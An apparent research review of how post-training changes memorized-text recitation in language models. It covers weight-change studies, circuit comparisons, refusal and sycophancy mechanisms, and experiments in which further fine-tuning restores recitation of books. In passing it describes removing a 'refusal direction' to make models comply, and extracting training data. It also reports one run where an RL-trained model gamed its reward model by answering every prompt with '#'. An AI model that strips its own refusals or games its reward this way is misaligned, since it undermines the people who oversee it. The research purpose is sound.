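The team's strongest evidence comes from freezing some weights during training. When they froze the weights that were both principal and large, training the remaining 70% or so closely followed ordinary training. Training only the principal weights worked worst. Rounding may also have slowed that version, but *GCPO* (2026) gives some independent reason to think principal directions are more sensitive. It reports that updates mostly avoid these directions over a whole run but overlap with them in occasional spikes, often before accuracy falls. In its experiments, the more overlap the researchers added, the further accuracy fell.

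*GRRR* (2026) finds that post-training leaves the singular values almost the same and mainly changes how the model combines existing patterns. When reinforcement learning follows supervised fine-tuning, it tends to use directions that the earlier stage didn't, and it sometimes partly reverses the earlier changes. A passage that one stage makes harder to recite could in principle become easier to recite after the next, and comparing only the first and last versions of the model can hide such changes.

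### Longer training and larger models

Many of these models are small and went through fairly short reinforcement learning by current standards. *PRISM* (2026) followed two model families for up to 960 training steps. Most of the total movement in the weights came in the first 200–400 steps, but the number of changed weights kept growing. Wu and colleagues saw similar growth in models with 1 and 4 billion weights.

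Zhu and colleagues examined a 1.5-billion-weight model that had trained for more than 3,000 steps on maths, code, science, logic and instruction following. This training left 38% of its weights unchanged, compared with 45–54% in three other models that started from the same point and specialized in maths or code. The broader mix of tasks may explain some of the difference.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model, is the best evidence that longer training doesn't always change a larger share of the weights. After about 8,000 steps, 86% of its weights counted as unchanged under Mukherjee and colleagues' looser rule. Larger models may keep more of their weights unchanged. After preference training in the Tulu 3 family, 95% of the weights were unchanged in the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 81% in the 8-billion-parameter version. But developers often make smaller updates at each step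 when training larger models, and rounding would then hide more of the changes.

These figures can't establish how much reinforcement learning changes today's leading models, because their developers rarely release the weights from before and after each training stage. A change of software alone could also alter the figures substantially. Gao and Gao propose rounding weights up or down at random, with the closer stored value more likely, so that small updates are preserved on average. With this method, the same kind of training would change many more weights.

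### Facts and refusals

A model can still use the same mechanism after most of its weights have changed slightly, so researchers also compare how base and post-trained models perform a task. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models whether statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were true. They then copied internal signals from a run with a true statement into a run with a matching false one, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". By copying one token and layer at a time, they mapped which signals made the model answer "TRUE".

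The maps for the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B were almost identical, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The team concludes that post-training doesn't change where a model stores facts. But the maps show only which layers and words matter on average across many statements, not whether the weights there changed. The team also set the weaker half of each map's range to zero, which hides small differences.

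Signals copied from the base model into the post-trained one almost always worked, while signals copied the other way often failed. Post-training seems to have kept the base model's way of representing facts and added to it.

Researchers can find a "refusal direction" by comparing a model's internal signals for harmful and harmless requests, then add it to make the model refuse or remove it to make the model comply. Du and colleagues found that this direction differed between base and post-trained models, while a similar direction for truthfulness was nearly the same in both. The post-trained model's refusal direction worked in the base model, but the base model's had only a limited effect in the post-trained one.

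The finding that facts stay in place while refusals change matches what the store-and-gate view would predict. Du and colleagues also cite work by Lee and colleagues in which preference training made a model less toxic by teaching it to bypass the components that promoted toxic text, without removing them. But a base model has had little or no training in refusing, so any view would predict a large change in refusals. None of these experiments checked whether a model withheld a passage it could otherwise recite.

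### Circuits that keep their parts but change in strength

When a prompt says that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, a model can follow either the prompt or its memory. Pandere and colleagues compared the circuits that resolve this conflict in the base and post-trained versions of three model families with 3 to 4 billion weights. The sets of most important attention heads in the two versions had an overlap of 0.60 to 0.82, where 1 means identical sets. For sets of equal size, 0.60 means that they share three-quarters of their heads.

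Although the heads were mostly the same, the base models followed a short false statement 65–87% of the time and the post-trained models only 22–37%. Suppressing or amplifying the heads moved the answers in the predicted direction in all 36 tests. The team concludes that post-training adjusted the circuit's strength without rebuilding it.

The evidence is weaker for the connections between components, which overlapped by only 0.39 to 0.61. The team treated high overlap between heads as enough to rule out rewiring, however much the connections changed. They also cite earlier work on arithmetic in which the important components stayed the same but the connections between them changed.

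In this case, post-training made the models rely more on memory. The effect nearly vanished when the false claim came in a longer, more convincing passage, which the models followed at least 88% of the time both before and after post-training. How much post-training changes a model's reliance on memory can therefore depend on the kind of prompt.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found that attention heads in the same model can change by different amounts. They studied questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly until the prompt suggests a wrong answer. Some heads in the earlier layers carry the suggested opinion, and others in later layers retrieve the answer. The team measured each head's effect by replacing its output with the output it produced for another version of the prompt. An effect of 1 would mean that the replacement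 fully restored the model's original preference.

The ten strongest heads had an average effect on answer retrieval of 0.117 in the base model and 0.118 after post-training. For the heads that carry opinions, the average effect rose from 0.051 to 0.116. That rise is probably exaggerated, because the team chose the ten opinion heads that were strongest after post-training, which favours heads whose measured effect happened to increase. Across all the early heads, effects were about a third larger in the post-trained model than in the base model. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both versions, as were nine of the ten strongest late heads.

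These results suggest that post-training might hardly change recitation, if recitation resembles answer retrieval. But the model retrieved answers here by choosing among four options in the prompt, whereas a model that recites must produce every word itself.

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied how an irrelevant number in a prompt shifts a model's numerical estimates. They compared the most important 5% of connections in base and post-trained versions of Qwen and Llama models. The two versions shared 64–66% of these connections, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Even an overlap this large doesn't guarantee that the two circuits work the same way.

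The team then tested whether one version's circuit worked in the other. With low irrelevant numbers, the base Qwen model's own circuit accounted for 92% of the number's effect, but a circuit of the same size from the post-trained version accounted for only 29%. Circuits for high numbers usually transferred better. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high numbers shared 66–71% of their connections, hardly more than the two versions' circuits did, yet the low and high circuits transferred well. So the few connections that differ after post-training can matter more than the many that stay the same.

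### One circuit at each stage of training

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) gives the clearest account of how post-training can change behaviour without rebuilding a circuit. It examines why models abandon correct answers after cues such as "I think the answer is B". In three models, resetting just eight attention heads reversed 69–92% of the changed answers. Most base models already followed such cues in plain text, which suggests the circuit developed in pretraining.

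The team copied some of the base model's weights for these heads into post-trained models. These weights help determine where a head gets information and what it passes on, but copying them made little difference to how often the models gave in to a cue. The team also fine-tuned a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations without cues. In chat format, it gave in at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. General training in how to act as an assistant was enough to make the existing circuit work in chat format.

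The final reinforcement learning stage made cues more influential in 12 of 13 tests. Gupta and colleagues looked for the source of this change by swapping attention patterns between the versions of two models from before and after this stage. They swapped the patterns in six middle layers, just below the first heads that attend to the suggested answer. This moved the effect of a suggested answer 61–73% of the way to the other version's level. In the first control tests on one model, swapping some random sets of layers worked about as well, apparently because those sets included the layer with another important head. Later random sets that avoided all the relevant layers had little effect.

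The change therefore depended largely on attention in layers before the main heads. Post-training could similarly make a memorized passage inaccessible by changing the signals that normally start its recitation, without changing the weights that store it. However, the team found that the circuit played only a modest role outside multiple-choice questions, so even its role in cue-following may be fairly narrow.

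Their results also show that the chat format can distort comparisons between base and post-trained models. Four of the six base models could barely answer questions in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In that format, post-training seemed to make four models more likely to give in. When the team tested both versions in plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four.

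### Recitation circuits before and after post-training

No study appears to have compared a model's recitation circuits before and after post-training. The closest work is by Lasy and colleagues, who identified circuits for starting and continuing a passage, but only in GPT-Neo, which has had no post-training. The comparisons above are mostly about facts, opinions and biases.

Findings about facts may not apply to memorized passages. A well-known fact appears in many wordings and helps a model predict a wide range of text, so the weights behind it may have high curvature. A memorized passage usually has one wording, and its details help predict little other text. Most of the circuit studies also check a single choice, such as true or false. If post-training slightly weakened every step of a process, a model could still get nearly all of those choices right but fail to recite 50 tokens without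 a mistake.

Gupta and colleagues' methods suggest how to fill this gap. Researchers could take a passage that a base model recites and its post-trained version doesn't, then copy the base model's MLP weights into the post-trained version, since MLP layers probably hold most of the stored details. In a separate test, they could keep the post-trained weights and substitute the base model's attention patterns. If only the attention patterns restored the recitation, the stored passage would have survived and post-training would have changed how the model finds it. If only the MLP weights restored it, post-training would probably have damaged the stored passage, although those layers could also contain part of a gate.

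OLMo 2 would be a good model for this because its developers have released its pretraining data and versions from several stages of post-training. The versions being compared would need to be given the same plain-text prompt. Otherwise, one might fail to reproduce a passage only because a chat template came before the passage's opening words.

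## What happens to recitation after post-training

Suppose a base model gives each token of a memorized 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, as long as the earlier tokens are correct. Sampling from the model will then produce the whole passage 61% of the time (0.99^50). Post-training could make this very rare by cutting the first token's probability to 0.01 and leaving the rest alone, or by lowering every token's probability to 0.90.

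| Model | Recites all 50 tokens | Recites the other 49 once someone supplies the first | Result with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61% | 61% | Recites |
| First token cut to 0.01 | 0.6% | 61% | Fails at the first token |
| Every token lowered to 0.90 | 0.5% | 0.6% | Recites |

Both changes suppress the passage about equally, but the first blocks access to the memorized text while the second weakens the memory itself. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measures memorization by the probability of producing an exact 50-token passage, which would be about the same for both changed models. As in the Privet Drive example, a greedy decoding test would mislead, because only the model with the intact memory would fail to reproduce the passage.

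Supplying the first token is a better test, but it can also mislead. Post-training might teach a model to avoid memorized wording at every token, which would make the stored text seem weakened. Or it might damage only the weights that link the prompt to the first token, perhaps in the circuits that start recitations. Supplying that token would then bring the passage back despite the damage.

### Scores at each stage of post-training

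In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) measured recitation in three versions of the open model Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a Tulu 3 version with only supervised fine-tuning, and the full Tulu 3 version, which also had preference training and reinforcement learning. (This is a different Chen from the one who studied sycophancy.)

| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After all post-training |
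|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a web page | 33.4% | 22.1% | 19.9% |
| Continuing a passage from a book | 16.0% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Quoting a named book or poem on request | 26.5% | 30.0% | 28.0% |
| Copying in creative writing | 17.3% | 15.0% | 8.7% |

In the first three tests, the score is the share of attempts in which the model reproduced more than half of the original wording in the right order. For creative writing, it is the share of 11-word runs that also occur in a large corpus of web pages, books and other text.

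The score for books fell by more than 90% and the score for web pages by 40%, while quotation on request rose slightly. The drop for books is evidence against the simple version of the hypothesis, in which memorized text runs through separate pathways that post-training leaves untouched, because recitation would then stay about the same. A uniform weakening of all memorized text would not explain the results either, unless the model had memorized the texts in the three tests to very different degrees.

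Nearly all of the drop in book recitation came during supervised fine-tuning, whereas most of the drop in creative copying came later. Supervised fine-tuning covers many ordinary tasks as well as refusals, so alignment training in the narrow sense may not have caused the drop in book recitation.

The quotation test used public-domain books and poems, which are the closest material in the four tests to the prayers and nursery rhymes that people with aphasia can sometimes recite. The models' memory of these texts seems to have survived post-training. However, post-trained models follow the test's instructions better than base models do, which could have hidden some loss of memory. The continuation tests can make memory loss look greater than it is, because a chat model that receives a page of a novel may comment on it instead of continuing it.

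Larger models show a similar fall in recitation of books. In *Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 70B reproduced much of five of nine books, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, but the instruction-tuned version scored low on all nine. In Llama 3.1 405B, Liu and colleagues measured book coverage of 92% in the base model and 10.5–24.5% after instruction tuning. Further training largely restored coverage.

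Ma and colleagues took all their books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly public-domain texts. Developers have little legal reason to stop a model from reciting *Alice*, so the suppression was probably not limited to copyrighted books. If there is a gate, it seems either to block recitation regardless of copyright or to be a side effect of teaching the model to answer in its own words.

*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) found that three instruction-tuned models could still recite many passages whatever text surrounded the prompt. Adding context lowered the overall recitation rate, mainly by stopping borderline recitations, but it made a few other passages easier to recite.

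Post-training may also weaken recall of facts. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) reports that a base model scored 0.68 and its instruction-tuned version 0.57 in a contest where models list every correct answer to a factual question. Khalil and Mourad attribute the drop to the tuned model's weights rather than the prompt format. This is compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that facts stay in the same place after post-training, because a model can recall a fact less reliably even if its location hasn't changed. The result is only loosely comparable to recitation, though, because a fact can be stated in any wording.

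### How far reinforcement learning lets a model drift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training program maximizes

reward − α × drift

where the reward is a score from a separate model trained on people's preferences, drift (the KL divergence) is the difference between the new and old models' probabilities, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

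*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) tested how this penalty affects memorized text. The researchers fine-tuned a small Gemini model on made-up Python programs, some containing invented file paths with people's names in them. Before they ran reinforcement learning on other code, the model reproduced the file paths in 54.8% of its completions.

| Strength of the penalty (α) | File paths reproduced after reinforcement learning |
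|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54.8% |
| 0.1 | 46.8% |
| 0.005 | 12.6% |

Whether the memorized file paths survived post-training therefore depended heavily on a setting that developers choose. Their survival is weak evidence of separate pathways unless we know how much training could change the model.

The penalty mattered much less for code that didn't contain the file paths. The fine-tuned model had memorized 319 of these examples, and 43–47% survived at each of the three settings. That is less than half, although the paper's summary says that most memorized examples survive. It isn't clear why the two kinds of text behaved so differently. Each invented path appeared in about 15 programs, and this repetition may have helped the paths survive at the stronger settings, but it didn't protect them at the weakest.

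The model had also learned all this text shortly before reinforcement learning began. Passages memorized during pretraining may be either more or less durable than this text, and *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* notes that little research has followed memorized text through reinforcement learning.

### Training models to copy less or more

Chen and colleagues also trained models specifically to avoid memorized wording. They found 16,000 web passages that a model could continue almost exactly, had another model paraphrase each one, and used preference training to make the paraphrase more likely relative to the original. The training program minimizes

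−log σ(β × [log(P(y)/P₀(y)) − log(P(x)/P₀(x))])

where x is the memorized passage, y is the paraphrase, P is the current model's probability for a text, and P₀ is the starting model's. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model's preference affects the loss. With β at 0.1, cutting the probability of the memorized passage to a hundredth of its original value lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.49, even if the paraphrase becomes no more likely.

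A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The program could therefore get the same improvement by making one token a hundred times less likely or by making each of 50 tokens about 9% less likely. These two cases are almost the same as the two models in the opening example. A gate and a weaker store can score equally well under the formula, so only experiments can show which one training produces.

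In the base Llama model, this training cut the score for web pages from 33.4% to 21.6% and the score for books from about 16% to 1.6%, although it included none of the test passages. Quotation on request fell from 26.5% to 1.5%. When the training used random web passages instead of memorized ones, the score for books fell only to 12.6%. The model had apparently learned a general tendency to avoid wording it had memorized, which is easier to explain with a gate than with separate damage to thousands of passages.

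Better evidence for a gate comes from a version of the full Tulu model that the team trained with instructions that either allowed or forbade copying. The model scored 16.1% on web pages and 27.5% on quotations when copying was allowed, and 7.6% and 10.5% when it was forbidden. The weights were identical in both conditions, so the model must still have held the passages it reproduced only when copying was allowed.

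However, even with the switch set to allow copying, the model scored 0.4% on reciting the books, far below the base model's 16%. The switch seems to control only the gate that this training created, so it can't show whether ordinary post-training had blocked the model's recall of the books or damaged its memory of them.

Preference training can also encourage copying. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) describes Quote-Tuning, which uses the same kind of preference training to make a model more likely to quote its pretraining data. Developers can therefore increase or reduce recitation, depending on which answers they mark as better.

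### Signs of damage to the store

Some training does seem to weaken a model's store of memorized text. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) reports that training Pythia models on text they had generated reduced both their recitation and the probability they assigned to pretraining text. It interprets the lower probabilities as a sign that the models' internal representations had changed, not only their output under greedy decoding.

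But a gate can lower these probabilities too. After Chen and colleagues trained Llama to prefer paraphrases, it gave lower probabilities to web text outside the training set, especially text it had probably memorized. They suspect the model learned to stop reciting a memorized passage after producing a long stretch of it. If so, the gate would act partway through a passage, and supplying the first words wouldn't open it.

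Continued pretraining, a milder kind of training, reduced recitation slightly. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares the base model Comma with a version further pretrained on two-thirds Danish text and one-third original data. When given the openings of original training documents, the base model copied a run of at least 50 tokens in 13.6% of outputs, and the further-trained version did so in 11.4%. The extra training was only 1.5% as long as the original pretraining, and the original data in the mixture may have reinforced some of what the model had memorized. Post-training usually includes much less pretraining text, so it could cause more forgetting per example.

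The kind of text may also affect whether it survives post-training. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) studied a model that fills in missing words instead of writing from left to right. Personal details the model had memorized in earlier fine-tuning largely survived instruction tuning. The paper suggests that instruction tuning partly overwrote emails because they resemble ordinary language, while unusual strings of digits survived because they have little to do with following instructions. This fits the argument that training on new answers rarely activates the weights behind unusual text. It also suggests that instruction tuning would be more likely to overwrite a prayer or a novel than a phone number.

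### Recitation in everyday use

Most recitation tests give the model the opening of a passage, which ordinary users seldom do. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) instead tested chat models on everyday tasks, such as writing a travel blog or a tutorial. It measured the share of each answer that belonged to a string of at least 50 characters also found in a large collection of web text. The average share ranged from about 7% for Gemini models to more than 15% for Claude 3 Opus.

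People wrote fewer such strings. For short stories and simple explanations, the median human text had none. Movie reviews were an exception, because some reviewers had plagiarized. Of 135 human reviews that overlapped heavily with web text, 101 were copied from older reviews on the same site and 21 from reviews elsewhere.

Some of the matching 50-character strings were stock phrases that many people could write independently, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", while others appear on only a handful of web pages. To separate memory from common phrasing, the team asked the models for news articles about real events from before and after their training. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. This suggests that about half of the overlap for those events would have occurred without any memory of the coverage.

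These results show that post-trained models still reproduce web text in normal use, but not whether they do so less than their base versions. Base models also recite much less when the prompt is an ordinary sentence. Barmina and colleagues found copied runs of at least 50 tokens in 0.4–0.9% of base models' continuations of everyday sentences, compared with 9.0–13.6% when the prompt was the opening of a training document. A low rate in a chat model's normal conversations therefore doesn't prove that post-training suppressed recitation.

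Instructions can reduce recitation without further training. When Aerni and colleagues told Llama 3.1 models not to reproduce existing text, the average overlap fell from about 16% to 6%. The models they tested still occasionally reproduced strings of 600–700 characters.

These models are from 2024, and newer ones may copy less. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had recent GPT models write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. With a few exceptions, such as the title of a well-known paper, the generated papers shared no long runs of words with the originals. Some of the originals were probably in the training data, but the models may never have memorized them, so this doesn't show that there was a gate.

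### Recovered or taught anew

Further training might bring a passage back by teaching it again rather than by restoring access to what the model had already memorized. The new training data could contain the passage, or practice at continuing old books could make the model better at guessing what any old book says next.

Ma and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama model further on books that were not part of the test. The five books that the base model could reproduce well became much easier to reproduce, and *Alice* came close to the base model's level. The other four stayed hard to reproduce. Two of these had joined Project Gutenberg after the model's training data ended, and the other two were obscure enough that they may not have been in that data.

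Scores on the unfamiliar books didn't improve, which suggests that the training didn't improve guessing in general. It doesn't seem to have strengthened recall in general either, because the base model's scores hardly changed after the same training, even though most of the books it knew, apart from *Alice*, still had room for improvement. The training mainly reversed an effect of instruction tuning.

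The control books were few and little known, though, and an unpopular book could be harder to guess for reasons other than its absence from the training data. In a larger test of 32 books, the five added to the library after the cutoff all scored low, including one with thousands of reader ratings.

The changes that restored recitation were largest in the model's early layers, where a much larger share of attention weights than MLP weights changed substantially. This is consistent with a gate that affects how the model finds a passage, while the passages themselves are stored mostly in the MLP layers. But Ma and colleagues measured each change relative to the size of the original weight, which makes changes to tiny weights look large. They also didn't test whether the largest changes would restore recitation without the many small ones.

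The evidence from Liu and colleagues is more disputed. A. Feder Cooper objects in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that their coverage measure counts matches as short as five words, while researchers normally require about 37. Capable models will produce many five-word matches by chance. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of hundreds of words, are genuine, and that further training can bring back text from earlier training.

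A long exact match is much better evidence of memorization than a short one. Barmina and colleagues cite a result from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) in which a model produced the exact next 10 tokens of unseen texts about 24% as often as those of training texts. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.02% for unseen texts and 0.74% for training texts.

When Liu and colleagues did the further training on one author's books and tested on other authors' books, 77% of the words they counted as covered were in matches of five to nine words, and only about 6% were in matches of 50 or more. The evidence is much stronger for some books, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where matches of 50 words or more covered 69% of the text.

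The team also compared different kinds of further training. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels brought back about as much text as training on modern copyrighted novels, while training on machine-written stories brought back far less. But Cooper points out that GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* still rose from 6.3% to 19.4% after training on the machine-written stories. Those stories didn't contain the novel, so short matches can evidently increase for reasons other than memory. Cooper argues that the team should have run the whole test on books published after the models' training, which would show how much coverage a model can reach without having seen the book.

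If the contrast with Woolf holds for long matches, it suggests the gate is more than a habit of refusing. Both kinds of training taught the same writing task, so both should have weakened such a habit. Real novels may have done more because they resemble pretraining data and move the model back toward its earlier way of continuing text.

Liu and colleagues support this idea with *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026), which found that mixing ordinary web text into fine-tuning made small models up to 1.87 times as data-efficient at learning a new task and improved an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. But Kotha and Liang didn't measure whether the models recovered old passages. Their finding that pretraining text can help during fine-tuning would hold whether memorized passages sit behind a gate or share weights with everything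 else.

### Formulas that post-training creates

Post-training also teaches models fixed phrases, such as "How can I help you today?" and "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Refusals vary so little in wording that Aerni and colleagues could remove many of them from their data with simple rules that matched openings like "I can't assist".

OLMo 2's developers traced one such phrase, "As an AI language model", to particular training examples. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), prompts in the fine-tuning data that mentioned a date cutoff made the model invent a cutoff date for itself and begin answers with the phrase. The developers removed those prompts when they trained other versions. The model may well have seen the phrase during pretraining, since chatbots' answers are common online, but fine-tuning made the model use it habitually.

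Reinforcement learning can create a formula without showing the model any example of it. In one of Pappu and colleagues' runs, the reward model had apparently come to give higher scores to comments, which start with "#" in Python. With a weak penalty for drift, the model ended up answering every prompt with only "#".

To recite longer text, a model usually has to be trained on examples of it. Pappu and colleagues found that their model memorized 17.6% of a set of programs when fine-tuned directly on them, but only 0.9% when the programs influenced it through a reward model, which passes on a score and not the text. Two other models memorized 18–20% through a form of preference training that uses the text directly. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that open models readily reproduce examples from their post-training data, sometimes word for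 word and often with small changes.

Greetings, apologies and polite refusals are the sort of phrase that Jackson called automatic, and in a chat model they are among the clearest products of alignment training. This is a serious problem for the idea that alignment training misses formulaic language. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an earlier study by Lin and colleagues that compared the token probabilities of base and aligned models. Most of the differences were in stylistic tokens. If alignment training mainly changed the mechanisms for composing new content, we would expect larger differences in the content and smaller ones in the stock phrases around it.

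A defender could limit the claim to text that the model memorized during pretraining. The claim would then depend on when the model learned a phrase, regardless of whether the phrase was formulaic. "I'm sorry" could count as both pretraining and post-training text, because it appeared in millions of ordinary conversations in the pretraining data and the model later learned to use it for refusals. The defender would still have to explain why Llama 3.1 8B lost most of its ability to continue books.

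None of these studies tested whether a stock refusal uses the same components as a memorized poem. If it does, post-training would be adding to the machinery for recitation while stopping the model from reciting some passages. Researchers could check by disabling the attention heads that a post-trained model needs to recite poems, then seeing whether its refusals lose their fixed wording or only become less frequent. They would also need to disable equally important heads elsewhere for comparison.
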